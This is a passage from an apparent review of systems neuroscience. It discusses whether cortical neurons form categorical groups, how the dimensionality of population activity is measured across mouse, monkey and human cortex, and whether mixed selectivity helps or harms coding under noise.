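In 2014, Raposo, Kaufman and Churchland applied the nearest-neighbour test to neurons in the posterior parietal cortex of rats making decisions, and found no groups. Hirokawa, Vaughan and colleagues (2019), in *Frontal cortex neuron types categorically encode single decision variables*, did find distinct groups in the orbitofrontal cortex, a frontal region involved in valuing outcomes. They used a variant of the test that allows for a stretched cloud, and their rats did a task that combined judging a stimulus with weighing rewards. Each group's profile matched one variable in a model of the rats' choices, such as confidence in the decision.

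Hirokawa and colleagues also sorted neurons by where they send their output. Orbitofrontal neurons that project to the striatum, a region beneath the cortex that helps select actions, carried a sustained signal of one variable, integrated value. This result is the hardest of theirs to dismiss as an artefact of clustering, because they defined the group by its wiring. They propose that frontal cortex forms a sparse and overcomplete code, as theorists have proposed for V1, and sends different parts of it to different targets.

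The choice of null doesn't explain the disagreement. A null that ignores the stretch of the cloud tends to produce false groups, yet Raposo's team used one and found no groups, while Hirokawa's team found groups with a stricter null. The two studies also differed in region and task, and either could matter. Onken, Xie and colleagues, in *Categorical encoding of decision variables in orbitofrontal cortex*, also argue for groups in the region Hirokawa's team studied, which points towards region as the explanation.

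The way cells are sampled may also explain the disagreement. In The Transmitter's *Most neurons in mouse cortex defy functional categories*, Liam Paninski of Columbia University argues that studies reporting specialised neurons typically lower a single electrode into the brain, which can miss quieter neighbours that respond to a range of things. The article describes a heated debate between supporters of the two views at a 2023 conference session.

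### Forty-three regions in one task

In *Rarely categorical, always high-dimensional*, Posani, Wang and colleagues (2024), including Paninski, tried to remove these differences by applying the same test to neurons recorded across the cortex during the same task. They analysed 13,733 neurons from 43 cortical regions in mice, recorded by the International Brain Laboratory consortium. A picture appeared on the left or right of a screen, and the mouse turned a wheel to bring it to the centre for a drop of water. The picture appeared on the left in 80% of trials in some blocks, and on the right in 80% of trials in others.

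The researchers predicted each neuron's firing on single trials as a weighted sum of eight variables: the block, the picture's side and contrast, the mouse's choice, the outcome, and the movements of the wheel, whiskers and tongue. The weights could change during the trial, but all neurons shared a small set of time courses, which limited the number of parameters. Summing each weight over the trial gave each neuron a response profile of eight numbers. The researchers dropped neurons whose firing the model predicted barely better than simple condition averages did, and tested only regions with at least 50 remaining neurons, about 20 of the 43.

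An algorithm then divided each region's neurons into the number of groups that gave the best silhouette score. The researchers ignored any group that came mostly from one recording session. After a correction for multiple tests, primary visual cortex, primary auditory cortex, and the upper-limb part of primary somatosensory cortex scored significantly higher than their matched Gaussian clouds. Even in these three regions, the groups were not well separated.

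In primary visual cortex, some groups reflected the block or whisker movement, and another reflected a combination of the picture's side, its contrast and the choice. In auditory cortex, reward and whisker movement mattered most. A textbook account of sensory cortex would not predict these groups. Posani and colleagues suggest that primary sensory areas inherit these groups from their different inputs, and that later areas mix them. Consistent with this, grouping weakened from sensory to cognitive areas, with a correlation of −0.63 between a region's position in the cortical hierarchy and its score relative to the Gaussian clouds.

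Groups reappeared when the researchers pooled neurons from regions that had shown none. Two sets of neighbouring regions, the somatomotor and medial ones, passed the test, as did the cortex as a whole, but the prefrontal and lateral sets did not. Pooling adds neurons, which by itself makes weak grouping easier to detect, but the two failures suggest that this isn't the whole explanation. Regions with stronger anatomical connections also had more similar average profiles. Specialisation in mouse cortex is therefore mostly between regions.

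Tests on other species are consistent with this. Khosla, Williams and colleagues, whose work on privileged axes supported specialisation at a large scale, did not find the same structure within the category-selective areas of human visual cortex. That result is preliminary and comes from MRI, which may be too coarse to detect groups of cells. However, van Dyck and colleagues found separate clusters of voxels for different body parts within the body area.

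### How groups limit the number of dimensions

If an area contains k groups of identical neurons, its activity spans at most k dimensions. Posani and colleagues worked out what happens when the neurons within a group differ. In their model, the groups have random profiles, each profile varies across conditions with a standard deviation of 1, and neurons scatter around their group's profile with a standard deviation of σ. With M conditions, the highest participation ratio is

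PR = M × k(1 + σ²)² / (1 + M + k(1 + σ²)²)

The formula follows from the definition of the participation ratio, which is the square of the sum of the eigenvalues divided by the sum of their squares. With many neurons, the eigenvalues add up to M(1 + σ²) on average, and their squares add up to M(1 + σ²)² + M(M + 1)/k. The quantity k(1 + σ²)² acts as the population's effective number of different neurons. The table shows the ceiling for five groups.

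| Spread within groups (σ) | 5 conditions | 16 conditions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.3 | 3.6 |
| 0.5 | 2.8 | 5.0 |
| 1 | 3.8 | 8.6 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 14.1 |

To compare this with the recordings, the team defined 16 conditions from four variables with two values each: side, contrast, block and whisker movement. Some regions don't distinguish all 16, so they repeatedly merged any conditions that a linear decoder could not tell apart. This left from 5 conditions in the nose area of somatosensory cortex to 16 in secondary motor cortex.

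The measured participation ratio rose from sensory to cognitive areas (a correlation of 0.75 with hierarchy position) and fell as grouping increased (−0.75). It also matched the formula's predictions fairly well (a correlation of 0.72 and a slope of 1.03, with a standard error of 0.28). However, the number of distinguishable conditions alone correlated with the measured ratio at 0.81, so the data support the role of the number of conditions better than that of the groups.

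### Separability and the change of title

The participation ratio stayed in the low single digits, although 16 points can span up to 15 dimensions. But shattering dimensionality was above about 0.9 in almost every region. Posani and colleagues tested 200 random dichotomies of the conditions that each region distinguishes, and defined shattering dimensionality as the share that a linear decoder classified with at least 65% accuracy. Bernardi and colleagues instead averaged the decoder's accuracy.

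Both choices make a high score easier to reach. A region that distinguished only left from right would score perfectly, since it would have only one dichotomy to separate. The 65% threshold is also low. Even a noiseless cube, with only three dimensions, would score 1, because the best linear readouts get at least 75% right for every dichotomy. Noise makes the real test harder, but a score of 0.9 still doesn't show that neurons mix variables nonlinearly.

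The preprint's title described the code as "always high-dimensional". A CNRS talk announcement, *Rarely categorical, highly separable neural representations along the cortical hierarchy* (2026), ties maximal separability to the information that each area encodes. According to SciTechDaily's *A Massive Study Reveals the Brain Is Far More Flexible*, the final paper appeared in *Nature* on 15 July 2026, also with "highly separable" in its title. The researchers don't seem to have explained the change in title publicly, but the results suggest they made it because dimensionality, as measured by the participation ratio, was modest and varied by region, and only separability was high everywhere.

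### What the mouse survey could have missed

The encoding model explained 16% of the variance in single-trial firing on average. Much of the rest is probably noise, since a neuron's firing varies from one repetition to the next, but some may reflect variables the model left out. Posani and colleagues omitted paw movements, body movements and pupil size because many sessions lacked the data. If neurons fall into groups based on their responses to one of these, the test wouldn't detect those groups.

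The model also adds up separate effects of the variables, so it misses interactions. To check whether this affected the result, the researchers repeated the test on average firing rates in the 16 conditions, which include any interactions. Grouping weakened along the hierarchy to nearly the same degree (−0.62), so the linear model is a smaller concern than the choice of task.

The mice did one fairly simple task, and many had practised it far more than they needed to. Studies of artificial recurrent networks have found that complex tasks require groups of units but simple ones don't, and that networks trained on several tasks often develop them. Posani and colleagues accept that recordings from animals doing several tasks might reveal more groups. Another explanation they offer is that specialised cells may save too little energy to matter next to the brain's large baseline consumption.

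The survey also can't rule out groups like the one Hirokawa's team identified by its wiring. It included one part of orbitofrontal cortex, which showed no significant groups, but it did not sort neurons by where they project, so it could have missed a small set of cells with a shared target. Cortical inhibitory neurons include types that differ sharply in shape and chemistry, so one might expect those types to respond differently. Posani and colleagues suggest that the types may not show up in responses to task variables, or may shade into one another.

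For these reasons, the survey is good evidence that strong, well-separated groups are uncommon within areas of mouse cortex during a familiar decision, but much weaker evidence about other animals or richer behaviour. Stefano Fusi, one of its senior researchers, says in the Zuckerman Institute's *Upending Decades of Debate, Scientists Discover Most Neurons are Jacks-of-All-Trades* that specialised neurons exist but are exceptions. His team and Ueli Rutishauser's group at Caltech are now looking for the same pattern in humans.

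Anne Churchland, who helped collect the mouse data and worked on the 2014 rat study, told The Transmitter that a brain with less structure is easier to build because its axons don't need precise targets. If so, a lack of groups needs no computational explanation.

### Separate patches for separate tasks in humans

People can apply almost any rule to almost any input. Imaging studies link this ability to the multiple demand network, a set of frontal and parietal areas active in many kinds of task. Tamber-Rosenau, Newton and Marois (2024), in *Flexible encoding of multiple task dimensions in human cerebral cortex*, asked whether the same tissue handles all these tasks or whether specialised patches lie side by side.

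They compared pairs of tasks that differed in one respect. In the first pair, people either chose one of six buttons according to a colour or pressed a single button unless a particular colour appeared. In the second, they remembered either the locations or the shapes of objects. In the third, from an earlier experiment with other participants, people matched either faces to button presses or sounds to spoken responses. The researchers subtracted each area's average activity, so a decoder could tell two tasks apart only from the pattern across voxels.

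The decoder could distinguish at least one pair of tasks in every cortical region that the tasks activated. The multiple demand network consisted largely of neighbouring sets of voxels, each specialised for one of the three distinctions. Tamber-Rosenau and colleagues conclude that flexibility comes mainly from specialised representations lying next to one another.

This is evidence against the idea that all of an area's tissue is equally involved in every task, but we again can't infer much about single cells from voxels. The voxels in the new experiments were about 3 millimetres across, and a patch of cortex that size is larger than most areas of the mouse brain. The human result is therefore easier to compare with the mouse survey's pooled regions, where groups did appear, than with its single areas.

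### Disagreement over definitions

Some of the conflict comes from different uses of the word "categorical". Posani and colleagues call a population categorical if its neurons form groups. Lang, Zheng and colleagues, in *Linear and categorical coding units in the mouse gustatory cortex*, use the word for a kind of response in single taste neurons. An area could have many neurons with categorical responses even if its neurons don't form groups.

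*GAC update* (Khosla, Benna and colleagues, August 2026) is a joint paper by researchers from several camps, including Fusi, a leading advocate of mixing, and Nancy Kanwisher, who identified the fusiform face area. They trace the seemingly contradictory findings to four problems: inconsistently defined terms, a failure to distinguish the tuning of single neurons from the geometry of populations, properties that depend on which variables the experimenter uses, and theories without clear criteria for testing them. They propose a definition and a measurable signature for each theory, and argue that many of the contradictions disappear once researchers specify the level of analysis and the coordinates.

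The rat and mouse studies show that a region can be specialised while its neurons are diverse, so both camps can be right at different scales. But Raposo's and Hirokawa's teams asked nearly the same question at the same scale, with closely related tests, and got different answers. Agreeing on definitions won't settle that disagreement; a laboratory would have to record parietal and orbitofrontal neurons in the same animals during the same tasks.

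## How many dimensions cortical activity has

The mouse survey found participation ratios in the low single digits across the cortex. Earlier recordings from mouse V1 had given estimates of around a thousand dimensions. Both figures can be right, because the estimate depends on noise, the number of neurons and conditions in the experiment, and the measure used.

### Why the count is hard

Noise increases the measured dimensionality of neural activity. Suppose the signal in 1,000 neurons varies along two axes, with a variance of 10 on each, and every neuron adds independent noise with a variance of 0.1. The noise has only a hundredth of the signal's variance along each signal axis, but it also spreads along the other 998 axes, raising the participation ratio from 2 to about 67.

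Small experiments can underestimate the dimensionality of cortical activity, since responses to M conditions can span at most M − 1 dimensions. *Exploring neural manifolds across a wide range of intrinsic dimensions* describes one set of mouse V1 recordings in which the estimate was about 30 when the animals saw 32 images and about 1,000 when they saw 2,800.

Measures also differ in how much weight they give to dimensions with little variance. A population's spectrum lists the variance along each dimension, from largest to smallest. Suppose the spectrum has 10,000 entries and the nth is proportional to 1/n. The embedding dimensionality is then 10,000, the participation ratio is about 58, and it takes about 865 dimensions to capture 75% of the variance.

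### Comparing repeats to remove noise

Cross-validated principal component analysis (cvPCA) uses two presentations of every image to remove noise. It finds the principal axes from the first presentation, then measures the activity along each axis in both presentations. For each axis, it multiplies each image's two values and averages the products over all the images.

Suppose an image moves the activity along some axis by s, and noise adds e₁ on the first presentation and e₂ on the second. The product is

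(s + e₁)(s + e₂) = s² + se₁ + se₂ + e₁e₂

The noise is unrelated to the signal and differs between presentations, so the last three terms average to zero over many images, leaving the variance of the signal. An axis that contains only noise scores about zero. In the example with 1,000 neurons, cvPCA would give roughly 10 for two of the axes and 0 for the rest.

### The 1/n law in mouse visual cortex

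Stringer and colleagues (2019), in *High-dimensional geometry of population responses in visual cortex*, applied cvPCA to the activity of about 10,000 V1 neurons recorded at once in awake mice that viewed about 2,800 natural images twice. The variance of the nth component was proportional to 1/n, so the tenth had about a tenth of the variance of the first. This relationship persisted after the researchers whitened the images, which removed the images' own power-law spectrum, so that spectrum does not fully explain it.

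They explain the law as a compromise between information and robustness. A population carries the most information if its variance is spread evenly over many dimensions, but such a code is fragile. They proved that if the variance of the nth dimension decayed more slowly than about 1/n, the code could not be smooth, and tiny changes in an image could dominate the population's activity.

In a simplified version of the argument, the stimulus varies in one way, such as the angle of a grating. As the angle goes through its full range, the activity along each axis rises and falls like a wave, with faster waves on later axes. A small change in angle moves the nth wave by an amount proportional to n, so its squared effect is proportional to n² times the variance on that axis. The sum of these effects is finite only if the variance falls faster than 1/n³.

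If the stimulus varies in d ways, there are many more slow waves to use up first. The nth axis then has a frequency of about n^(1/d), and the variance has to fall faster than

1 / n^(1 + 2/d)

Natural images vary in so many ways that 2/d is close to zero, so the limit is about 1/n. The measured spectrum almost exactly matched that limit, and Stringer and colleagues concluded that V1's code is as efficient as it can be while staying smooth.

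*Increasing neural network robustness improves match to macaque V1 eigenspectrum* found an exponent close to one in macaques as well, though from only 166 neurons. It also reports that more robust artificial networks have spectra closer to the macaque's, as we would expect if smoothness matters.

### What the re-analysis changed

In *Revisiting the high-dimensional geometry of population responses in visual cortex*, Pospisil and Pillow (2024) found that cross-validated PCA (cvPCA) removes noise from the variances but not from the axes, because it estimates the axes from a single noisy presentation of the stimuli.

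Suppose neuron 1 has a signal variance of 4 and no noise, and neuron 2 has a signal variance of 1 and a noise variance of 6. Their total variances are 4 and 7, so the first principal axis points along neuron 2. With enough images, cvPCA estimates the signal variances as 1 and 4, in that order, although the true spectrum is 4 and 1. With thousands of neurons, axes misplaced by noise flatten the estimated spectrum.

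Their own method uses the averages of the signal variances, of their squares, of their cubes, and so on, without estimating the axes. Each average can be estimated without bias by combining responses to different images from different presentations, so that the noise cancels. The researchers then look for a spectrum that reproduces these averages. In simulations modelled on the mouse data, where they knew the true slope, cvPCA underestimated it and the new method recovered it.

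When they applied the method to the seven original recordings, no single power law fitted. The variance fell roughly as 1/n^0.5 over the first ten dimensions and as 1/n^1.2 after that. The table compares idealised versions of the two spectra, each with 10,000 dimensions.

| | 1/n law | Broken power law |
|---|---|---|
| Participation ratio | 58 | 78 |
| Dimensions for 75% of the variance | 865 | 275 |
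| Share of variance in the first 10 | 30% | 30% |
| Share of variance in the first 100 | 53% | 64% |

With the slopes fitted to each recording, Pospisil and Pillow found that the participation ratio was on average 1.68 times what a 1/n law predicts, but that 357 dimensions were enough for 75% of the variance, compared with 902 under the 1/n law. The participation ratio depends mostly on the largest variances, and it rises because the first ten are more equal than under a 1/n law, although their combined share is the same. The number of dimensions needed for 75% of the variance falls because the later variances shrink faster. The published version, *Revisiting the high-dimensional geometry of population responses in the visual cortex* (2025), calls the representation "substantially lower-dimensional", which fits the 75% measure but not the participation ratio.

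The new slopes also weaken the smoothness explanation. A tail slope of 1.2 is steeper than the limit requires, so smoothness no longer predicts the exact shape of the spectrum. The shallow slope at the start doesn't violate the limit, which applies only to how the tail decays. Pospisil and Pillow suggest that noise could explain the shape instead. Earlier theory found that the most efficient linear code spreads variance evenly when its inputs are clean but concentrates it in fewer dimensions when they are noisy.

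The estimate of the tail also depends on the assumption that the spectrum consists of two power laws, because fewer than 3,000 images aren't enough to estimate 10,000 separate variances. The evidence against a single 1/n law is strong, but the evidence about the far tail is weaker.

The first ten dimensions also had signal-to-noise ratios at least 4.9 times that of the average single neuron, because many neurons share the same tuning and their noise partly averages out. A downstream cell could therefore read these dimensions much more easily than it could read most individual neurons.

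### A million neurons

Stringer's recordings covered only a small patch of cortex. Manley, Demas and colleagues (2024), in *Simultaneous, cortex-wide and cellular-resolution neuronal population dynamics reveal an unbounded scaling*, imaged up to a million neurons across the mouse cortex almost simultaneously. The number of dimensions kept growing as they included more neurons, with no sign of levelling off. Sixteen dimensions related to behaviour accounted for half of the variance. The rest had no immediate link to behaviour, and the researchers interpret them as internal variables, some possibly cognitive.

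Dimensionality is unbounded by some measures but not by others. The number of small dimensions grows without limit, but if sixteen dimensions hold half of the variance, the participation ratio can't exceed 64, however many neurons the recording includes. It reaches 64 only if the sixteen are equal in size and the other half of the variance is spread infinitely thinly.

This growth is consistent with the task-complexity bound, which applies to activity averaged over the conditions of a task. Manley and colleagues counted dimensions of moment-to-moment activity, which includes everything else the animal's brain is doing. For the same reason, we can infer little from their result about how many dimensions the cortex uses to represent a stimulus or a rule. A dimension with no link to behaviour is not necessarily cognitive either, since it could equally reflect an unmeasured part of the animal's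 state.

Alipasha Vaziri, who led the work, asks in Rockefeller University's *Innovative microscopy tech answers fundamental questions* why such a redundant, energy-intensive scheme would have evolved if only a few dimensions mattered. The question is fair, but redundancy can be useful, as the reliability of the first ten dimensions in V1 shows.

### Scale-free activity in human visual cortex

Gauthaman, Ménard and Bonner (2025), in *Universal scale-free representations in human visual cortex*, used functional MRI data from people who had each viewed about 10,000 photographs several times. Their method uses one group of images to find axes that two sets of responses share, then measures the shared variance along those axes on other images. The two sets can come from one person viewing the images twice or from two people viewing the same images. Unlike cvPCA, the method finds the axes from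 the variance the two sets share, so noise does not systematically bias their directions.

The variance in visual cortex activity followed a power law across nearly four orders of magnitude of dimensions, and many of the dimensions were shared between people. A power law has no natural cut-off, so the researchers call the spectrum scale-free and the dimensionality "ill-defined". On this view, any estimate of the number of dimensions depends mostly on the size of the dataset.

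Gauthaman and colleagues averaged over groups of neighbouring dimensions to detect the smallest ones. The result is evidence that the groups contain signal, but not that every dimension in them does. The slope was about 1.6, steeper than the mouse figure, but they warn that it depends on the estimator and that the two can't be compared. MRI also blurs fine patterns of activity. They saw a similar slope in a frontal region, where the signal was about ten times weaker.

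Other imaging work from 2025 found scale-free (power-law) activity in most areas of the human ventral visual stream, but not in some of the higher ones. The same work found scale-free activity in artificial networks trained without a specific task, but it disappeared after further training on one. A scale-free spectrum may therefore indicate a general-purpose representation, in a brain or in a network.

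### Rising or falling towards prefrontal cortex

Studies disagree most about how dimensionality changes from sensory to frontal areas. Brincat, Siegel and colleagues (2018), in *Gradual progression from sensory to task-related processing in cerebral cortex*, recorded from six areas in monkeys that sorted stimuli by shape, direction of motion and colour. Activity in two visual areas closely followed the stimulus, while lateral prefrontal cortex mostly represented the rule and the category. Dimensionality fell steadily from sensory to frontal cortex, whereas in the mouse survey it rose.

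The tasks can explain much of this. The mice saw a picture that varied only in its side and contrast. An area that responded only to the picture could distinguish at most four of the 16 conditions, and four conditions span at most three dimensions. An area that also tracked the block and the whiskers could span up to 15. The monkeys' stimuli varied in many more ways, so visual areas had plenty to represent, but the monkeys had to sort them into a few categories. In each experiment, dimensionality was highest in the areas that had the most distinctions to represent. This fits the survey's finding that the number of conditions a region could distinguish predicted its participation ratio better than grouping did.

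A difference between species can't be the whole explanation, because results conflict within one species. In the two-object memory task, monkey prefrontal activity reached the maximum of 24 dimensions. Medical Xpress' *As brain extracts meaning from vision, study tracks progression of processing* (2018) suggests that prefrontal neurons take on whatever dimensionality the goal requires. The choice of measure may also contribute to the conflict, since the two-object estimate counts a small dimension as fully as a large one if a readout can use it. The mouse results also suggest that dimensionality depends on what the animal is doing. V1 had hundreds of dimensions when the animals viewed thousands of images and only a few when they did a simple task, though the two figures come from different measures.

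Dimensionality also depends on training. *Low-dimensional encoding of decisions in parietal cortex reflects long-term training history* compared monkeys trained only to sort directions of motion into categories with monkeys that had first learned to discriminate directions. In the first group, parietal responses were mainly two-dimensional and separated the categories strongly. In the second group, the responses kept more of the layout of the directions.

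*Coordinated multi-level adaptations across neocortical areas during task learning* reports that, as mice became experts, dimensionality fell in primary somatosensory cortex and one posterior parietal area but not in another. The researchers matched the number of neurons across sessions, so the decrease did not come from recording fewer neurons. However, they measured single trials, so it could reflect noise becoming more correlated between neurons rather than a loss of task variables. The decreases in both areas agree with the one Wójcik and colleagues saw as their monkeys learned one rule.

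Task and training are therefore the best-supported explanations, and the measure probably adds to the conflict. Whether species also matters is unknown. To find out, a laboratory would have to give mice and monkeys the same task with similar training and analyse their cortical activity with the same measure.

### Few variables or many

In recordings from V1, hundreds of dimensions carry a repeatable signal about natural images, even after the correction to cvPCA. This rules out a strong version of the few-variables view, in which a handful of latent variables drives activity everywhere in the cortex. A weaker version, in which a few dimensions hold a large share of the variance, is still consistent with the data, since ten dimensions hold about 30% of the signal variance in V1 and sixteen hold half of the variance across the mouse cortex.

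Sadtler and colleagues showed that monkeys struggled to produce motor cortex activity outside the usual manifold within a day. The many dimensions found in V1 don't weaken that evidence either.

The results are also weak evidence for the view that neurons mix variables to gain dimensions. That view predicts more dimensions than there are variables, and natural images have an enormous number of variables. Neurons that each took a weighted sum of pixels could fill thousands of dimensions without nonlinear mixing, and so could a sparse code with one feature per neuron. A better test is a task whose variables the experimenter controls and can count, such as the two-object task, where the recorded activity had more dimensions than pure neurons could produce.

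A repeatable signal along a small dimension also doesn't show that the brain uses that signal. In an artificial network, researchers can test whether the small dimensions matter by deleting them and checking whether the output changes. The equivalent experiment in the cortex would have to alter activity along one small dimension spread over thousands of cells without changing activity along the large dimensions.

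## Whether mixing helps or harms when neurons are noisy

Extra dimensions can protect a population's code from noise, which is useful even if the population never has to learn a new task. Johnston, Palmer and Freedman argue in *Nonlinear mixed selectivity supports reliable neural computation* that, for the same energy, cells responding to combinations of features place stimuli further apart in activity space than pure cells do, so noise is less likely to cause one stimulus to be mistaken for another. Orhan and Ma (2015) came close to the opposite conclusion in *Neural population coding of multiple stimuli*. They found that mixing made it much harder to recover separate stimuli from noisy cells.

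### How combinations increase the distance

Suppose four neurons signal an object's colour (red or blue) and shape (square or circle). In a pure code, each neuron responds to one feature, such as red, so each object activates two neurons. In a conjunctive code, each neuron responds to one combination, such as red square, so each object activates one. Johnston, Palmer and Freedman measure energy as the sum of the squared firing rates. If each object is allowed one unit of energy, the two active neurons in the pure code each fire at 0.71, while the one active neuron in the conjunctive code fires at 1.

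| | Pure code | Conjunctive code |
|---|---|---|
| Rates for a red square | 0.71, 0, 0.71, 0 | 1, 0, 0, 0 |
| Rates for a blue square | 0, 0.71, 0.71, 0 | 0, 1, 0, 0 |
| Squared distance between them | 1 | 2 |

The pure code uses half its energy on the "square" neuron, which does not help distinguish the two objects. In general, if there are K features and each cell responds to a combination of O of them, the squared distance between the closest stimuli, per unit of energy, is 2O/K.

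To convert distances into error rates, Johnston, Palmer and Freedman add independent noise of equal size to every neuron and assume an optimal decoder that chooses among the known stimuli. For the four objects above, if the square root of the energy is four times the standard deviation of the noise, their formula gives error rates of about 4.6% for the pure code and 0.7% for the conjunctive code. If it is six times, the rates are about 0.27% and 0.003%. The gap widens with more features, and they estimate that a pure code can make several orders of magnitude more errors than the best mixed code.

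A population with dense, irregular responses could do as well against this kind of noise as one whose cells each fire for a single combination. The pure code places the four objects at the corners of a square, and the conjunctive code places them at the corners of a tetrahedron, where every pair is as far apart as opposite corners of that square. Rotating the tetrahedron can make the responses dense and irregular, but it keeps these distances.

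The size of the advantage depends on how we count energy. If we ignore baseline firing and count only departures from each cell's average rate, the conjunctive code's advantage in squared distance shrinks from 2 times to 1.33 times. Johnston, Palmer and Freedman found that mixed codes also perform better when the total number of spikes is limited, and under two kinds of noise that grow with the firing rate.

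### Where pure codes still win

Conjunctive codes need more neurons as features take more values. Six features with ten values each need 60 pure neurons, but a million if every neuron responds to a combination of all six. Idle neurons use energy too. Once Johnston, Palmer and Freedman included that energy, they could guarantee that some mixed code beats the pure one only when the total energy is at least n²K² in their units, where K is the number of features and n is the number of values per feature. For two features with ten values, that is 400. Below that, pure cells can be better. Their estimates for a cubic millimetre of mouse cortex favour mixed codes over a wide range of stimulus sets, often with cells that combine only some of the features.

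Pure codes can also do better when small mistakes matter less than large ones. In a fully conjunctive code, the responses to any two stimuli are equally far apart, so the decoder is as likely to mistake an edge at 90° for one at 180° as for one at 100°. The pure code therefore has a lower average squared error when energy is scarce, though the conjunctive code does better once enough energy is available. Cells that respond to a range of neighbouring values reduce the problem. The decoder then makes more mistakes, but most are close to the right answer.

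Noise already in the inputs is harder to deal with. If it shifts a feature to a neighbouring value, it harms all the codes equally, but if it can replace the value with any other, some highly mixed codes make more errors than less mixed ones. In the network model from *Reservoir Computing Properties of Neural Dynamics in Prefrontal Cortex*, adding noise to the inputs reduced both mixed selectivity and performance, and units with the most complex selectivity disappeared fastest. Nonlinear mixing was similarly lost on the monkeys' error trials in the two-object task.

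Brains may do best with a mix of pure and conjunctive cells. *Optimal dynamic coding by mixed-dimensionality neurons in the head-direction system of bats* simulated such mixed populations. When the decoder had little time, conjunctive cells helped most if 50–80% of the population was pure, because they prevented many of the very large errors that occurred with pure cells alone.

Johnston, Palmer and Freedman also looked for mixing where it would not help flexible behaviour. They analysed recordings from the parietal cortex of monkeys that were sorting directions of motion into categories while the cells also encoded an unrelated feature. The cells mixed the two features nonlinearly, although this would not have helped any linear readout the task required. This fits the idea that mixing improves reliability, but it also fits the idea that a circuit with imprecise wiring mixes its inputs whether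 or not that helps.

### Recovering two stimuli at once

Orhan and Ma studied how well a decoder can recover individual objects when several appear together. Physiologists often find that a cell's response to two objects is a weighted combination of its responses to each object alone. In Orhan and Ma's comparisons, this mixing usually reduced the decoder's accuracy more than either halving the cells' gain (the factor that scales their firing) or doubling their variability. The loss grew with the number of objects.

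A small linear example shows why. Let x be the value of one stimulus and y the value of the other, and suppose two groups of cells respond with

- group 1 = 0.75x + 0.25y
- group 2 = 0.25x + 0.75y

plus independent noise of equal variance. To recover x, a decoder has to take 1.5 times the first response and subtract 0.5 times the second. The noise in the estimate then has 1.5² + 0.5² = 2.5 times the variance it would have if group 1 responded to x alone. Doubling the variance of the cells' noise would only double it. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4 the factor is 13, and with equal weights the decoder can recover only the sum.

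Mixing by itself does not cause this loss. If the groups respond with 0.8x − 0.6y and 0.6x + 0.8y, the decoder recovers both values with no extra noise, because the two sets of weights are perpendicular. Orhan and Ma found that variety in how cells mix the stimuli, and a specific pattern of correlated noise, can undo part of the loss.

The two theories reach different conclusions because they consider different decoding tasks and different kinds of mixing. In Johnston, Palmer and Freedman's theory, the decoder names one combination from a known list, and cells respond to conjunctions of different features, which moves the population responses to different combinations further apart. In Orhan and Ma's theory, the decoder estimates each stimulus, and cells blend their responses to two objects, which often moves the population responses to different pairs closer together.

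Changing the readout can reverse the result even when the code and the task stay the same. Suppose colour and shape each take ten values, and a readout must tell red from blue whatever the shape. With a pure code, it compares two cells. With a conjunctive code, a linear readout has to add up the ten "red" cells and subtract the ten "blue" ones, so it collects noise from all twenty although only one is active. At equal energy, red and blue are 45% as far apart, relative to the noise, as in the pure code. A nonlinear decoder that first picks out the most active cell avoids much of this noise.

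*A distributed and efficient population code of mixed selectivity neurons* compared mixed and pure cells in simulated populations with Poisson noise, whose variance equals the average spike count. The mixed cells encoded the XOR of two cues more accurately than the same number of pure cells and carried more information about it per spike, but they carried less information about either cue alone.

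Other work supports Orhan and Ma's concern about separate stimuli. Keemink and van Rossum (2017) modelled a population that encodes several stimuli at once and found that noise biases the estimates and makes their errors strongly correlated. The bias disappears without noise, but shrinks only slowly as noise falls. *Neural coding of multiple motion speeds in visual cortical area MT* reports recordings from neurons in a visual area specialised for motion, made while monkeys saw two overlapping patterns moving at different speeds. A decoder could recover both speeds when one was four times the other, at least at low and intermediate speeds, but mostly failed when one was only twice the other.

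The same issue arises with superposition in artificial networks, where interference from other features acts much like noise. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, note that bounds that seem to conflict often assume different decoders, feature statistics or permitted errors. In their simplest example, two features share one dimension. As the features become rarer, a decoder that sets negative values to zero reads both almost perfectly, while every linear decoder misses at least half the variance of each. Whether mixing helps or harms a network therefore depends on the readout.

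### The best fraction of active cells

Barak, Rigotti and Fusi studied cells that mix their inputs through random connections. They asked which coding level best balances telling conditions apart against treating noisy versions of the same condition alike.

Suppose each cell sums randomly weighted inputs from a stimulus and a context, which have equal influence on average, and fires if the sum passes a threshold. The threshold sets the coding level. The table shows the share of variance across conditions that comes from nonlinear mixing, and how similar the population's responses are to two noisy versions of the same condition whose inputs have a correlation of 0.9.

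| Coding level | Variance from nonlinear mixing | Correlation between responses to noisy versions |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 33% | 0.71 |
| 10% | 50% | 0.65 |
| 1% | 76% | 0.54 |

Sparser activity gives a readout more of the interaction signal but also amplifies noise, as in the expansion models. Barak and colleagues found that the best fraction of active neurons depends on the task, but was close to 10% in all the realistic cases they analysed. *Sensory encoding and memory in the mushroom body* gives a compatible figure for expansion layers, whose responses vary more from trial to trial when fewer than 10% of the cells respond.

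The fly's Kenyon cells, at 6%, are near this optimum for random connections, but this only weakly supports the theory because other theories also predict sparse activity in these cells.

### How downstream areas read visual cortex

Most of these theories assume a readout that gives more weight to informative cells. *Network influence determines the impact of cortical ensembles on stimulus detection* (Adesnik and Bounds, 2025) tested this assumption in the visual cortex of mice using holographic optogenetics, in which a patterned laser activates chosen cells that carry a light-sensitive protein.

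The Transmitter's *Null and Noteworthy* describes an experiment in which mice learned to lick a spout only when tilted lines appeared on a screen. The researchers recorded which neurons responded to the lines, then activated either those neurons or a random set. The mice did equally well in both cases. They did better when the lines evoked more activity in visual cortex overall.

Adesnik and Bounds conclude that downstream areas add up the activity of visual cortex without favouring the better-tuned cells. Their comparison with decoders suggests that a weighted sum would have detected the lines better, and in the study's 2024 preprint they call the mice's strategy "simple, albeit suboptimal". An animal's brain therefore doesn't always use the information that an experimenter's decoder can extract.

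If all readers weighted every cell equally, the larger distances in a conjunctive code would be useless. Every object produces the same total activity in both codes for coloured shapes, so such a reader could not tell any two objects apart. But the mice only had to notice whether something was there, and total activity is a reasonable guide to that. When a task requires telling stimuli apart, which cells are active matters more. In *Cortical layer-specific critical dynamics triggering perception* (2019), researchers stimulated groups of mouse neurons that preferred one orientation, and the animals made the matching choice.

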